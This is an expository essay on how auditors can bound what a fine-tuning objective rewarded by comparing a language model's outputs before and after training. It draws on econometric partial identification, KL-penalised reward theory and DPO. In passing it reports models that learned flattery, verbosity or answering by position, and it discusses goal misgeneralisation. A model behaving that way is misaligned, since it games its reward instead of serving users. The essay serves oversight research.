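# What comparing a model before and after fine-tuning can reveal about its training objective

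## The inference problem and the idea of an identified set

Fine-tuning further trains a working language model, usually to make it safer, more helpful or better at some task. An auditor may have copies of a model from before and after a round of fine-tuning and want to know what the training rewarded. The developer may not have disclosed this, or may not fully know. The auditor can give both versions the same prompts and compare their answers, but cannot observe the objective directly, and more than one objective might have produced the same change.

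Econometrics, the branch of economics that deals with drawing conclusions from data, has a theory for problems of this form called partial identification. The aim is to find every answer consistent with the evidence, rather than a single best guess. No single paper appears to have applied the full theory to pairs of model versions, but parts of it exist in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour, and in model diffing, the study of what changed between two versions of a model.

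### Fine-tuning and reward

A language model assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y to a prompt x. Researchers call this rule from prompts to probabilities a policy. Here π0 is the earlier model's policy and π1 is the later model's. A behavioural contrast is any measured difference between the two models' outputs on the same prompts. The most detailed contrast is the log-ratio, log π1(y|x) − log π0(y|x). If fine-tuning doubles the probability of a response, its log-ratio is log 2, about 0.69, whether the probability rose from 1 percent to 2 or from 40 percent to 80.

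Much fine-tuning uses reinforcement learning. The model produces responses, a scoring procedure assigns each response y to a prompt x a numerical reward r(x,y), and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers can rarely score exactly what they want, so they train on a stand-in, which *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) calls a proxy reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the proxy is a second model trained to predict human preferences. In mathematics and programming, it is often an automatic check. These checks are also incomplete, because reward procedures for mathematics typically ignore the intermediate steps and a finite list of tests cannot cover everything a program might do.

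Training on the reward alone can pull a model far from where it started, so developers commonly subtract a charge for moving away. As Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin write it in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026), the algorithm maximises

r(x,y) − β [log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)],

where π is the model in training and π_ref is a fixed reference model, usually the version from which training began. The number β sets the strength of the charge. A response that has become twice as probable as it was under the reference model costs 0.69β. Averaged over the model's own responses, the bracket equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and the charge is therefore known as the KL penalty. It already complicates the auditor's task, because a small change in behaviour might reflect a weak reward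 or a strong penalty.

Some fine-tuning has no explicit reward and trains the model to imitate example responses, so the objective is to give those examples high probability. The term "training objective" covers both this case and fine-tuning with an explicit reward. A released model has usually passed through several stages of training. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) notes that each stage has its own objective and a constraint that keeps the model close to the previous stage. The difference between two public releases may therefore reflect several objectives.

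Even the developer can be unsure what a training stage rewarded. A reward model is a large neural network, and Chen and colleagues observe that its complexity makes its objectives hard to discern. Models can then pick up shortcuts that nobody intended, such as flattering the user or writing at length.

### The training objective and the goal a model acquires

The training objective is a property of the training process, and the goal the model comes to pursue, if it has one, can differ from that objective even when the reward contains no mistake. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes language models trained on multiple-choice questions arranged so that the correct answer was option A. The reward correctly identified the right answers, yet the models learned to choose by position. On those questions, "choose the correct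 answer" and "choose option A" lead to the same responses, so both rules earned the same reward.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term goal-environment ambiguity for cases where two goals lead to the same behaviour throughout training but different behaviour elsewhere. Goal misgeneralisation, which Langosco and colleagues demonstrated in 2022, occurs when a model keeps its abilities in a new setting but directs them at the wrong goal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) distinguishes this from cases where training produces a system that is itself an optimiser and whose objective departs outright from the training objective.

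An auditor must therefore make two inferences, one from behaviour to the training objective and another from the training objective to the acquired goal, and bounds on one are not bounds on the other. Suppose the auditor of the multiple-choice models tries new questions, with the right answers spread over all the options, and finds that the later version favours option A. The conclusion "training rewarded position" would be wrong about the rule behind the answer key but would predict the model's later behaviour well. Conversely, a developer who publishes the reward code establishes what the training rewarded but not what goal the model acquired.

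### What unlimited data could settle

An auditor who reads twenty responses from each version will be unsure of many things. Reading twenty million would remove some of that doubt but not all of it. Econometricians have distinguished these two kinds of doubt since 1949, when Tjalling Koopmans proposed a thought experiment in which the researcher knows the exact probability distribution of the observations, which no finite sample can provide. Anything still undetermined with that knowledge is a problem of identification, and the rest of the doubt is sampling error.

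Manski (2026) explains in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that assumptions and data together yield conclusions. Data alone are never enough, because researchers need assumptions to connect what they observe to what they want to know.

The definitions follow from the thought experiment, and *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) gives them in a general form. Let θ be the unknown quantity and φ be everything we could learn from unlimited data of the available kind.

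- Two values of θ are observationally equivalent if both would produce exactly the same φ.
- The identified set is the set of all values that are observationally equivalent to the true one, given the assumptions.
- θ is point-identified if that set has a single member.

Lewbel illustrates the identified set with household budgets. A researcher knows the average share of household budgets spent on food and wants to know the average share spent on clothing. If food takes 30 percent, clothing takes between 0 and 70 percent, and that range is the identified set. More data on food spending would not narrow the range, but it still rules out a clothing share of 80 percent.

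In an audit, θ is the training objective and φ is the pair of policies π0 and π1 on the prompts the auditor can access. The definitions apply unchanged, but the language-model examples are illustrations, not published results.

### Missing answers

Charles Manski started the modern literature in 1989 by asking what share of people who were homeless at one date had a home six months later. Interviewers could not find everyone again, and the people they missed might have fared quite differently from those they found.

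The same problem arises in any survey with missing answers. Suppose that 80 percent of the people in a random sample respond to a yes-or-no question, and that half of those who respond say yes. The share of yes in the population is

(share of yes among respondents × 0.8) + (share of yes among non-respondents × 0.2) = 0.40 + 0.2u,

where u is the unknown share among the people who did not respond. Since u is a share, it lies between 0 and 1. If u is 0, the population share is 40 percent; if u is 1, it is 60 percent; and every value in between corresponds to some possible u. The identified set is the interval from 40 to 60 percent. These are Manski's worst-case bounds, so called because they assume nothing about the missing answers.

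The width of the interval equals the rate of non-response and does not depend on the sample size. A survey ten times as large, with the same response rate, would estimate the two endpoints more precisely but still leave them 20 points apart. Dominitz and Manski (2025) stress in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* that narrowing the interval requires a different type of data, such as official records on the people who did not respond, or an added assumption. The formulas for election polls that Dominitz and Manski (2024) derive in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* can be used to calculate how much each assumption narrows the interval in this example.

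| Assumption about non-respondents | Share of yes in the population |
|---|---|
| None | 40 to 60 percent |
| Between 30 and 70 percent of them would say yes | 46 to 54 percent |
| Their share of yes is within 10 points of the respondents' share | 48 to 52 percent |
| Their share of yes equals the respondents' share | 50 percent |

The assumption in the bottom row is the usual one in survey research, and statisticians call it "missing at random." It yields a single number, but the survey data can never refute it because it concerns answers that nobody gave. Manski calls this trade-off the Law of Decreasing Credibility, meaning that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them become stronger. The law does not determine how far researchers should narrow the range, but it does require them to state the assumption behind each narrowing.

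In the summer of 2024 the New York Times and Siena College polled 1,532 registered voters, with a response rate of about 1.4 percent. Among those who chose one of the two main candidates, 54.4 percent preferred Donald Trump, with a conventional margin of error of 2.5 points. With no assumption about the other 98.6 percent of voters, the identified set runs from below 1 percent to above 99 percent. Dominitz and Manski instead assumed that non-respondents were no more favourable to Trump than respondents, and at most 10 points less so, which gave an estimate of 49.5 percent, plus or minus 5.1 points. The published margin of error covered only sampling error, which was the smaller part of the uncertainty.

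The worst-case bounds depend on the fact that a share must lie between 0 and 1. If a quantity has no such limits, its average could be anything, even when only a small part is missing. Rewards have no natural ceiling, so an auditor who wants a worst-case bound on average reward needs to assume some limits. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, for example, takes rewards to lie between −1 and 1.

Assumptions can also narrow a range by letting a researcher combine sources. In one of Manski's examples, the records of three clinicians put their patients' survival rates between 0.4 and 0.7, between 0.2 and 0.6, and between 0.5 and 1. If the true rate is the same for all three groups, it must lie in all three intervals, so it is between 0.5 and 0.6. The narrowest interval, 0.4 to 0.7, adds nothing to this result. An auditor with several batches of tests can narrow a range in the same way, but the result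 may be wrong if the batches do not share the same underlying quantity.

### Sharp bounds and normalisations

Bounds are sharp if they are the tightest that the data and assumptions allow. The survey bounds are sharp, but sharpness is easy to lose. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, gives an example in which researchers observe outcomes for two-thirds of a population, spread evenly between 0 and 3. For any threshold, the survey formula bounds the share of the population below it. Molinari constructs a distribution that satisfies these bounds at every threshold but places only one-ninth of the population between 1 and 2. Checking one threshold at a time would not rule this distribution out, but it is impossible because a third of the observed outcomes, or two-ninths of the population, already lie between 1 and 2.

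Molinari uses the term "outer region" for a collection that contains the identified set and possibly some impossible values. Outer regions are often much easier to compute than the identified set, and they sometimes suffice. If every objective in an outer region rewards flattery, then so does the true one, provided that the assumptions hold. If only some of them do, the auditor can't tell from the outer region alone whether the true objective could reward flattery.

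Other members of an identified set express the same preferences with different numbers. For example, one reward might give two responses to a prompt 3 points and 1 point, while another gives them 103 and 101. An algorithm that compares responses to the same prompt with one another will produce the same behaviour from both rewards. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows more generally that when an agent's probability of choosing an action rises exponentially with the action's value, its behaviour determines only a class of equivalent rewards. A normalisation is a convention that selects one member of such a class, for instance by setting the reward of one chosen response to zero.

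As Lewbel points out, whether the convention is harmless depends on how the researcher uses the result. Setting the reward for one response per prompt to zero does not change the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt, but it does affect comparisons between prompts. An auditor therefore could not conclude from the normalised rewards that training rewarded good medical advice more than good poetry, because that ranking would be a product of the convention.

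### A short history

Economists used the idea of an identified set before it had that name. In 1934 the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch derived bounds on the slope of a regression line when the explanatory variable contains measurement error. Ten years later Jacob Marschak and William Andrews bounded the production functions of firms, partly by assuming that firms optimise. An auditor makes a similar assumption when inferring a model's reward from its behaviour on the premise that training succeeded.

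For decades such results stayed scattered. In 1954 the statisticians Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey suggested that survey researchers allow for the largest error that missing answers could cause. Cochran later dropped the idea because the resulting ranges seemed too wide to be useful. Manski holds that a wide range is itself a result, and that researchers who find one should admit they cannot draw the conclusion they hoped for.

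Systematic work on partial identification began with Manski's papers of 1989 and 1990. Elie Tamer extended it to economic models that allow several outcomes and do not specify which will occur. In 2002, Manski and Tamer published methods for statistical inference on quantities that the data confine only to a set. Confidence regions for such quantities come from this line of work. According to Manski, partial identification is now a mainstream part of econometrics but remains at the fringe of statistics and computer science.

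Throughout his work, Manski has argued mainly against choosing one hypothesis, often the simplest, from several that fit the data equally well. He knows of no serious reason to think simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. The case for simplicity may be stronger in an audit than he allows, since people design training objectives and may well prefer ones they can describe briefly. But this is an assumption about developers, and the auditor should state it as one. It is also much less plausible when the reward comes from a neural network trained on thousands of human judgements.

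### What data an auditor may have

The size of the identified set depends on what counts as data, and auditors differ widely in what they get to see.

The most basic form of access lets an auditor send prompts to both versions and read the sampled replies. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) gave this access to an AI agent and asked it to infer what the fine-tuning was for. The agent received some stored responses from the fine-tuned model and could ask both versions a limited number of questions. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a similar agent could try at most five prompts. The instructions in the 2025 experiment called for one specific, falsifiable description, or "inconclusive" if ambiguity remained when the question budget ran out. An identified set would be an intermediate answer, more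 informative than "inconclusive" but less specific than a single description.

An auditor may also see the probabilities of tokens, the words or pieces of words in which language models write. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives π(y|x), from which the auditor can compute the log-ratio. *Diff Mining* (2026) needs only the logits, the raw scores that a model converts into token probabilities, to collect the tokens that fine-tuning made more probable across a body of reference text. In models where researchers had planted biases, it found more than a third of the biases without any prompts aimed at them.

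In Koopmans's thought experiment, sampled text and token probabilities give nearly the same information, because someone who could draw unlimited responses to a prompt would eventually learn the probability of each one. For a fixed list of prompts, token probabilities therefore mainly reduce sampling error and leave the identified set unchanged. The practical gain can still be very large, because a response that occurs once in ten million draws may never appear in a sample. The exception is that many services remove improbable tokens before sampling, and then even unlimited text cannot show how probable those tokens were.

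Intermediate checkpoints, the copies of the model that the developer saved during training, are another type of data. Chen and colleagues require the whole sequence, arguing that without it a researcher struggles to separate tendencies the model already had from behaviour that the reward reinforced. They also need the reward scores that the training procedure gave to particular responses, and they judge a proposed objective by how much of those scores it fails to explain. Reward scores change the problem more than any other kind of access, because the auditor no longer has to infer the reward for scored responses and can instead describe it and study how it applies to unscored ones. An outside auditor will usually depend on the developer for both checkpoints and scores.

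Some auditors can also examine a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. These may differ between two versions even where the outputs agree. An auditor generally cannot determine facts about the training procedure, such as the value of β or the choice of prompts, from the two finished models. If the developer does not supply these facts, the auditor has to make assumptions about them, and the resulting bounds are no more credible than those assumptions.

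## What two versions reveal when training is assumed optimal

An auditor can turn log-ratios into statements about reward by assuming that training succeeded completely, meaning that the later model maximizes expected reward minus a KL penalty for moving away from the earlier model. Real training falls short of this ideal, but the ideal case is useful because it has an exact solution, and anything an auditor can't determine in this case also can't be determined under weaker assumptions.

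### The exponential tilt

Take a single prompt x. A candidate policy π earns the penalised score

J(π) = Σ π(y|x) [ r(x,y) − β log( π(y|x) / π0(y|x) ) ],

where the sum runs over all responses y, and β is greater than zero. To find the best π, first move the reward inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / [ π0(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) ] ).

The quantities in square brackets are positive but do not usually add up to 1. Let Z(x) be their sum. Dividing by it produces a proper probability distribution,

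π_r(y|x) = π0(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

and substituting this into the previous line gives

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_r).

The first term is the same for every candidate. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π_r is the unique maximiser. Statisticians call π_r an exponential tilt of π0 because it multiplies each response's probability under π0 by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward.

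*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) sets out this derivation step by step. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives a shorter proof that requires only a positive β and an upper limit on rewards. The objective predates both papers and came from optimal control. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) cites 2017 work that applied it to language models under the name "conservative fine-tuning".

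If training reaches the optimum, then π1 equals π_r, and taking logarithms gives

log π1(y|x) − log π0(y|x) = r(x,y)/β − log Z(x).

The auditor can measure the left-hand side. The right-hand side contains the reward, the penalty strength and a constant that depends only on the prompt.

### One prompt with three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The numbers are invented for illustration.

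| Response | Earlier model | Later model | Log-ratio | Reward, setting A to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.69 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.15 | −0.69 | 0 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.10 | 1.79β |

Fine-tuning halved the probabilities of A and B, so they have the same reward. The later model still gives A more often than B only because the earlier model did, but someone who read only the later model's outputs might conclude that training favoured A. C's probability tripled, so its log-ratio exceeds the others by log 6, or 1.79, and its reward is higher by 1.79β.

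The penalty explains why the later model does not always answer C. A model that did would get a reward of 1.79β and a penalty of 1.61β, for a net score of 0.18β. The earlier model would score 0.36β if left unchanged, and the later model in the table scores 0.69β.

The auditor needs β to express the gap in units of reward. If the developer says only that β was between 0.05 and 0.2, the gap is between 0.09 and 0.36. Comparing the two models can't narrow this range, because every β in it, paired with the matching reward, produces exactly the same two models.

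Knowing something about the reward can limit or even determine β. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the gap between two rewards is at most 2, so β is at most 1.12. If the reward was 1 for passing a check and 0 for failing it, the gap is exactly 1, so β must be 0.56.

### What the log-ratios fix and what they leave open

For a single prompt, the log-ratios determine the ranking of responses by reward and the relative sizes of the reward gaps between them. If β was the same for all prompts, reward gaps can also be compared across prompts. For example, if the log-ratios of two responses to another prompt differ by 3.58, their reward gap is twice the gap between C and A.

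The constant for each prompt remains unknown, so comparing the two versions can't distinguish rewards that differ only by an amount that depends only on the prompt, as Rafailov and colleagues prove. In *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates*, Ortega (2026) similarly shows that updates that follow Bayes' rule exactly determine relative incentives within a context, but not the absolute level of reward. When a model acts over several steps, even more rewards become equivalent.

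As derived above, the constant β log Z(x) is the best penalised score available on prompt x. A developer who knows the reward can estimate this constant by sampling from the reference model. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (Brantley, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does so with eight responses per prompt. An auditor who does not know the reward cannot do this, but a few disclosed scores would help a great deal. Scores for two responses to one prompt determine β, provided that their log-ratios differ. For example, if a developer disclosed that A scored 0.7 and C scored 0.9, β would be 0.2/1.79, or about 0.11. Once β is known, a single score on any other prompt determines that prompt's constant and therefore the rewards of all its responses.

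A disclosed value of β may be less informative than it seems. Brantley and colleagues use two values in the same training run, 0.5 for estimating the constants and 0.001 for updating the model. At the optimum, a β of 0.001 would multiply the odds of a correct answer by e to the power 1,000. Their largest model, with 7 billion parameters, still got about a quarter of the MATH500 problems wrong, so it was far from that optimum. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) reports that training can also solve a different problem from the stated one, because even an unbiased estimate of the KL penalty can bias the model's updates, depending on how the code uses it.

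Many developers now omit the penalty. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) cites several projects that reported better performance with β = 0. Without the penalty, the tilt formula does not apply, and the optimum may not be unique. Dymetman points out that, with a pass-or-fail reward, a model that always gives the same correct answer earns the same reward as one that spreads its responses over all the correct answers.

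When there is no penalty (β = 0), assuming perfect training misleads an auditor. Language models normally give every response some positive probability. Without a penalty, such a model is optimal only if all responses have the same reward, because otherwise it could do better by dropping the worse ones. An auditor who assumed perfect training would therefore conclude that training rewarded every response equally. Auditing runs without a penalty requires methods that allow for imperfect training.

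The reference model is another matter on which the auditor depends on the developer. Mittal and colleagues note that it need not be the earlier model. In some of their experiments it is a tempered version, in which each response's probability under the earlier model is raised to a power α and rescaled. The optimum is then proportional to π0 to the power α, times exp(r/β), and the log-ratio becomes

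r(x,y)/β + (α − 1) log π0(y|x) − constant.

With α = 2, the same probabilities in the table imply that B beats A by 0.51β and C beats A by 2.71β, so A and B are no longer tied. Mittal and colleagues include the case where the reward is zero and training only makes the model more confident in responses it already preferred. An auditor who took the earlier model as the reference would instead infer a reward for giving likely answers. Both accounts predict the same probabilities, so only information about the training setup could distinguish them.

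### Responses that a version rarely gives

An auditor who works from samples will never see many of the possible responses. Suppose the earlier model gives a certain response 1 percent of the time and the later model does not give it once in 10,000 samples. If the later model's true probability of giving it were above about 0.03 percent, the response would have appeared at least once with 95 percent probability, so the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that its log-ratio is below log(0.0003/0.01), or about −3.5.

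The log-ratio has no matching lower limit. The later model might give the response once in a million times, for a log-ratio of −9.2, or once in a trillion, for −23. The auditor can conclude that the response's reward is at least 3.5β below that of a response whose probability did not change, but not whether training penalised it mildly or very severely. This matters in safety audits because the behaviour of most interest is often one that the later model has stopped showing.

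Limits on the reward would supply the missing bound. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and β is 0.2, the log-ratios of any two responses to the same prompt can differ by at most 10. An auditor with access to token probabilities would not have this problem for any response they thought to check.

Even full access to both models cannot determine the reward of a response that the earlier model cannot produce. A tilt multiplies the earlier model's probabilities, so a response with zero probability stays at zero whatever its reward. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, make the same point about a training method whose target is a tilt of a frozen reference model. The method can only preserve or reweight what the reference already contains.

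Language models rarely assign a response a probability of exactly zero, but many responses are so improbable that they never arise during training. The reward procedure never scores them, so any change in their probability comes from how the network generalised from other responses. The formula would still assign them rewards, but the auditor would have little reason to believe those numbers.

### Inference from pairs of samples

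The same theory gives auditors a way to work from text alone. Draw one response to a prompt from each version, shuffle them and call them y and y'. Either y came from the later model and y' from the earlier one, or the reverse, and before reading them the two cases are equally likely. By Bayes' rule, the probability that y came from the later model is

π1(y|x) π0(y'|x) / [ π1(y|x) π0(y'|x) + π0(y|x) π1(y'|x) ].

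Dividing the top and bottom by the first product shows that this depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. The constant for the prompt cancels, leaving

1 / (1 + exp(−[ r(x,y) − r(x,y') ] / β)).

This probability is the logistic function of the reward gap divided by β. In the three-response example, when a pair contains C and A, the probability that C came from the later model is 6 in 7. When a pair contains A and B, each has a probability of one half of having come from the later model.

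An auditor could therefore train a classifier to predict which of two responses came from which version. If the classifier's probabilities are accurate, its log-odds estimate the reward gap in units of β, so the auditor doesn't need token probabilities. Both responses must answer the same prompt, or the constants don't cancel.

Rafailov and colleagues used almost the same cancellation in 2023 to train models. They started from the Bradley–Terry model of human choice, in which the probability that a person prefers one response to another is the logistic function of the difference in reward. They replaced each reward with β times the log-ratio plus the constant, which let them fit the language model directly to people's choices, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. They called the method direct preference optimisation (DPO) and β times the log-ratio the implicit reward.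 GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries of Reddit posts above human-written ones about 61 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for a standard reinforcement-learning method.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that each class of equivalent rewards contains exactly one that equals β times the log-ratio of some model, so the implicit reward is also a normalisation. In the example, this reward is −0.69β for A and B and 1.10β for C, which preserves the gaps in the table. Reading the log-ratio as a reward is on firmer ground for a model trained with DPO, because β times the log-ratio is the reward that the procedure fitted to the preference data, whether or not the fit was good.

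### Why one pair of versions cannot test the assumption

Comparing the two models cannot show that training was optimal. For any earlier and later models that give every response a positive probability, and any positive β, we can define the reward as β times the log-ratio. Substituting this reward into the tilt formula returns the later model exactly. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) uses this fact to treat any fine-tuned model as the solution of a reward problem, and *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) restates it as a theorem.

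This generality is convenient for engineers, who can apply the method to a model without knowing how it was trained, but it is a serious weakness for auditors. The formula would return a reward even if someone had produced the later version by adding random noise to the earlier version's weights. If the auditor mixed up the two versions, every reward gap would change sign and C would become the worst response in the example, but the fit would be just as perfect. The two versions alone therefore can't show whether the assumption of optimal training holds, just as survey responses alone can't show whether the missing answers are "missing at random".

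Adding a restriction on the reward can make the combined assumptions testable. If the auditor assumes that the reward was a pass-or-fail check, all passing responses to a prompt must share one log-ratio, and all failing responses another. The three-response example meets this condition, with C as the only pass. If the later model had instead given A, B and C probabilities of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.60, the log-ratios would have been −0.51, −1.10 and 1.10, three different values that no pass-or-fail reward could produce.

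Dymetman argues that when a network cannot represent the ideal distribution, lowering β tends to concentrate the network's probability on a few correct answers. Some correct answers then gain probability while others lose it, even though they all receive the same reward. The auditor could not tell from this result which assumption had failed.

Disclosed scores allow a stricter test. Two scores on a prompt determine β and the constant, which then predict any third score. If A scored 0.7 and C scored 0.9, then B must have scored 0.7. Any other score for B would mean that training was not optimal or that the assumed reference model is wrong.

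### Checkpoints trained with different penalties

Another test needs no scores at all. Suppose a developer trained two models from the same starting point on the same reward, but with penalties of different strength, β_a and β_b. If both runs reached their optimum, then for any two responses to a prompt,

β_a × (difference in log-ratios in run a) = β_b × (difference in log-ratios in run b),

because both sides equal the same reward gap. The differences in one run must therefore be proportional to those in the other, with a single factor for every pair of responses and every prompt. The auditor does not need to know either penalty. One pair of responses is enough to estimate the factor, and all the others test it.

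In the three-response example, halving β should double every difference between log-ratios. The new model would give A, B and C probabilities of 0.0625, 0.0375 and 0.90. Suppose the developer's second model gave 0.10, 0.05 and 0.85. A and B would then have log-ratios of −1.61 and −1.79. Their log-ratios were equal in the first run, so changing the penalty could not explain the gap.

When the auditor knows the penalties, the same comparison can also show whether the earlier model was the reference used in training. The auditor plots the difference in log-ratios between two responses against 1/β. If the earlier model was the reference, the points lie on a straight line through the origin. If training used another reference, the line misses the origin by an amount that reflects how that reference and the earlier model differ on the two responses. The auditor needs two penalties to draw the line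 and a third to check that it is straight.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) prove the relation behind these tests in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*. They show that optimal models with different penalties are all geometric mixtures of the reference model and any one aligned model. They wanted to save computing time by predicting how a model would behave under another penalty without training it. To generate text from a predicted model, they combine the logits of the reference and aligned models one token at a time, which only approximates the exact mixture over whole responses.

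They then compared predicted models with models trained from scratch. In a toy task, the reward was 0 for a summary within a set range of lengths and −1 otherwise. The predicted and retrained models produced summaries of similar length. In a more realistic task, they trained a model to summarise Reddit posts with a β of 0.1 and predicted how it would behave with β values from 0.01 to 0.2. Another language model judged summaries of 1,000 posts, and the predicted and retrained models had generally similar win rates.

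In *DeRaDiff*, Manujith, Teoh and colleagues (2026) extended the method to image generators. They trained versions of one model with six penalties between 500 and 10,000, then compared 15 pairs of predicted and retrained models on PickScore, an automatic measure of how much people would like an image. The mean error was 0.00036, which is small relative to the average score of 0.23 but about a quarter of the scores' standard deviation of 0.0014.

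Both results are encouraging but are weak evidence for the auditor's purposes. Two models can match on summary length, win rate and image scores while assigning very different probabilities to individual responses. Neither study compared log-ratios, and no published work appears to have run the proportionality test on a pair of fine-tuned language models.

Some developers could run the test with little or no extra training. Liu and colleagues note that practitioners usually choose β by training several models with different values, so the necessary checkpoints may already exist. But an auditor would need assurance that the checkpoints came from separate training runs, because mixing the logits of two existing models produces a third that would nearly pass the test, whatever reward the original training used.

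### After supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model by imitation, with no reward, but the formula still converts the log-ratios into an implicit reward. Mitchell and colleagues did this with Vicuna, which its developers fine-tuned only on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared.

The log-ratio means something different when the later model was trained to imitate examples. With unlimited examples and a sufficiently flexible network, the later model's probabilities match the frequencies in the examples, whatever the earlier model was like. The log-ratio then measures how much more common a response is in the examples than in the earlier model's output. A response that is very common in both has a log-ratio near zero, even if the developer included it thousands of times.

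Suppose the examples contain A, B and C in the proportions 0.25, 0.15 and 0.60. Supervised fine-tuning from the earlier model in the table produces the same later model as before, and C has the highest implicit reward. If training instead starts from a model that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.20, 0.20 and 0.60, the examples, training objective and final model are the same, but the log-ratios are 0.22, −0.29 and 0, so A has the highest implicit reward. Under the tilt formula, by contrast, changing the starting model would change the final model but not the reward gaps.

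Several papers nevertheless describe supervised fine-tuning as a way of learning rewards. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) prove that the objective of supervised fine-tuning is a special case of inverse Q-learning, a method for inferring rewards from demonstrations. They extract a reward for each token from the fine-tuned model, and training the model further with this reward improved its scores on instruction-following tests. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025) treats both supervised fine-tuning and DPO as cases of finding an implicit reward. In *Portable Reward Tuning*, Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025) show that training a reward with the usual imitation loss raises it for the example response and lowers it for the original model's average response.

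These results show that a reward can summarise what imitation changed, and such a summary can be useful. Mitchell and colleagues added the log-ratio from a pair of small models to the log-probabilities of a large model that had not been fine-tuned. On average, this recovered nearly 70 percent of the gain in factual accuracy that a large fine-tuned model has over a small one. But an implicit reward that works well is not evidence that the developer used a reward in training.

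The distinction almost disappears when a developer selects the examples by their score. Suppose the earlier model generates many responses and the developer trains it only on those that pass a check. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) proves that this maximises a lower bound on the expected reward. With unlimited data, the trained model has the earlier model's distribution restricted to passing responses. Dymetman shows that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty approaches the same distribution as β shrinks towards zero. An auditor who saw only the two versions could not tell which procedure the developer had used, but would correctly infer in both cases which responses passed.

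## Multi-step tasks and the rewards that no behaviour can tell apart

The formula for a single prompt treats a whole response as one choice. But a language model chooses one token at a time, and a model working as an agent also chooses which tools to call and responds to their results. Training can reward any of these steps. One developer might score only the finished program, while another also gives credit for writing a test first. An auditor may be unable to determine which scheme was used, even from a perfect comparison of the model before and after fine-tuning.

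### Moving credit between two tokens

Suppose a response consists of two tokens. The first is A or B, the second is X or Y, and the earlier model gives each of the four possible responses a probability of 0.25. Training gives the response AX a total reward of 1 and the other three a total of 0, and β is 1. At the optimum, the later model gives AX a probability of 0.475 and each of the others 0.175. The training code could divide these totals between the two tokens in several ways.

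| Token | Paid at the end | Split evenly | Paid at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| A as first token | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B as first token | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X after A | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Y after A | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| X or Y after B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three columns produce the same later model, because each complete response has the same total in every column. To turn "paid at the end" into "split evenly", the developer adds 0.5 to A and subtracts 0.5 from both tokens that can follow it. If the developer subtracted only from X, AY would total 0.5, and its probability in the later model would be 0.26 instead of 0.175.

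The general operation is potential shaping. Let a state s be everything that has happened so far, an action a be the next token or tool call, and s′ be the state that follows. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. Give every state a number Φ(s), its potential, with zero for finished episodes. Shaping replaces the reward r with

r′(s,a,s′) = r(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

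In the example, γ is 1, and a potential of 0.5 for the state after A gives the middle column. Over a whole episode the potentials cancel in pairs, so the total reward changes only by the potential of the starting state, which doesn't depend on what the model does. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal.

Comparing the two models fails to reveal credit only when later steps subtract it again. If a developer adds a bonus for writing a test and never subtracts it, the total rewards change, and so do the log-ratios. But a developer can move any reward for text to the last token without changing the optimum. The comparison therefore can't contradict a developer's claim that training scored only finished answers, provided that training was optimal and the final score could have been anything. If training stops short of the optimum,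 rewarding steps along the way may produce a different model from rewarding only the last token, because the algorithm gets different signals during training.

### One free number for every state

How large is the set of equivalent rewards? Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, described it exactly for agents that receive an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping their choices random. A KL penalty equals such a bonus plus a known reward of β log π0, so the result carries over to fine-tuning with the log-ratio in place of the log-probability:

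r(s,a) = β [log π1(a|s) − log π0(a|s)] + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)].

Here v(s) is the best penalised score still available from state s, and E averages over the states that might follow. The auditor can measure the bracketed expression but not v, and each choice of v gives exactly one reward that fits the two models.

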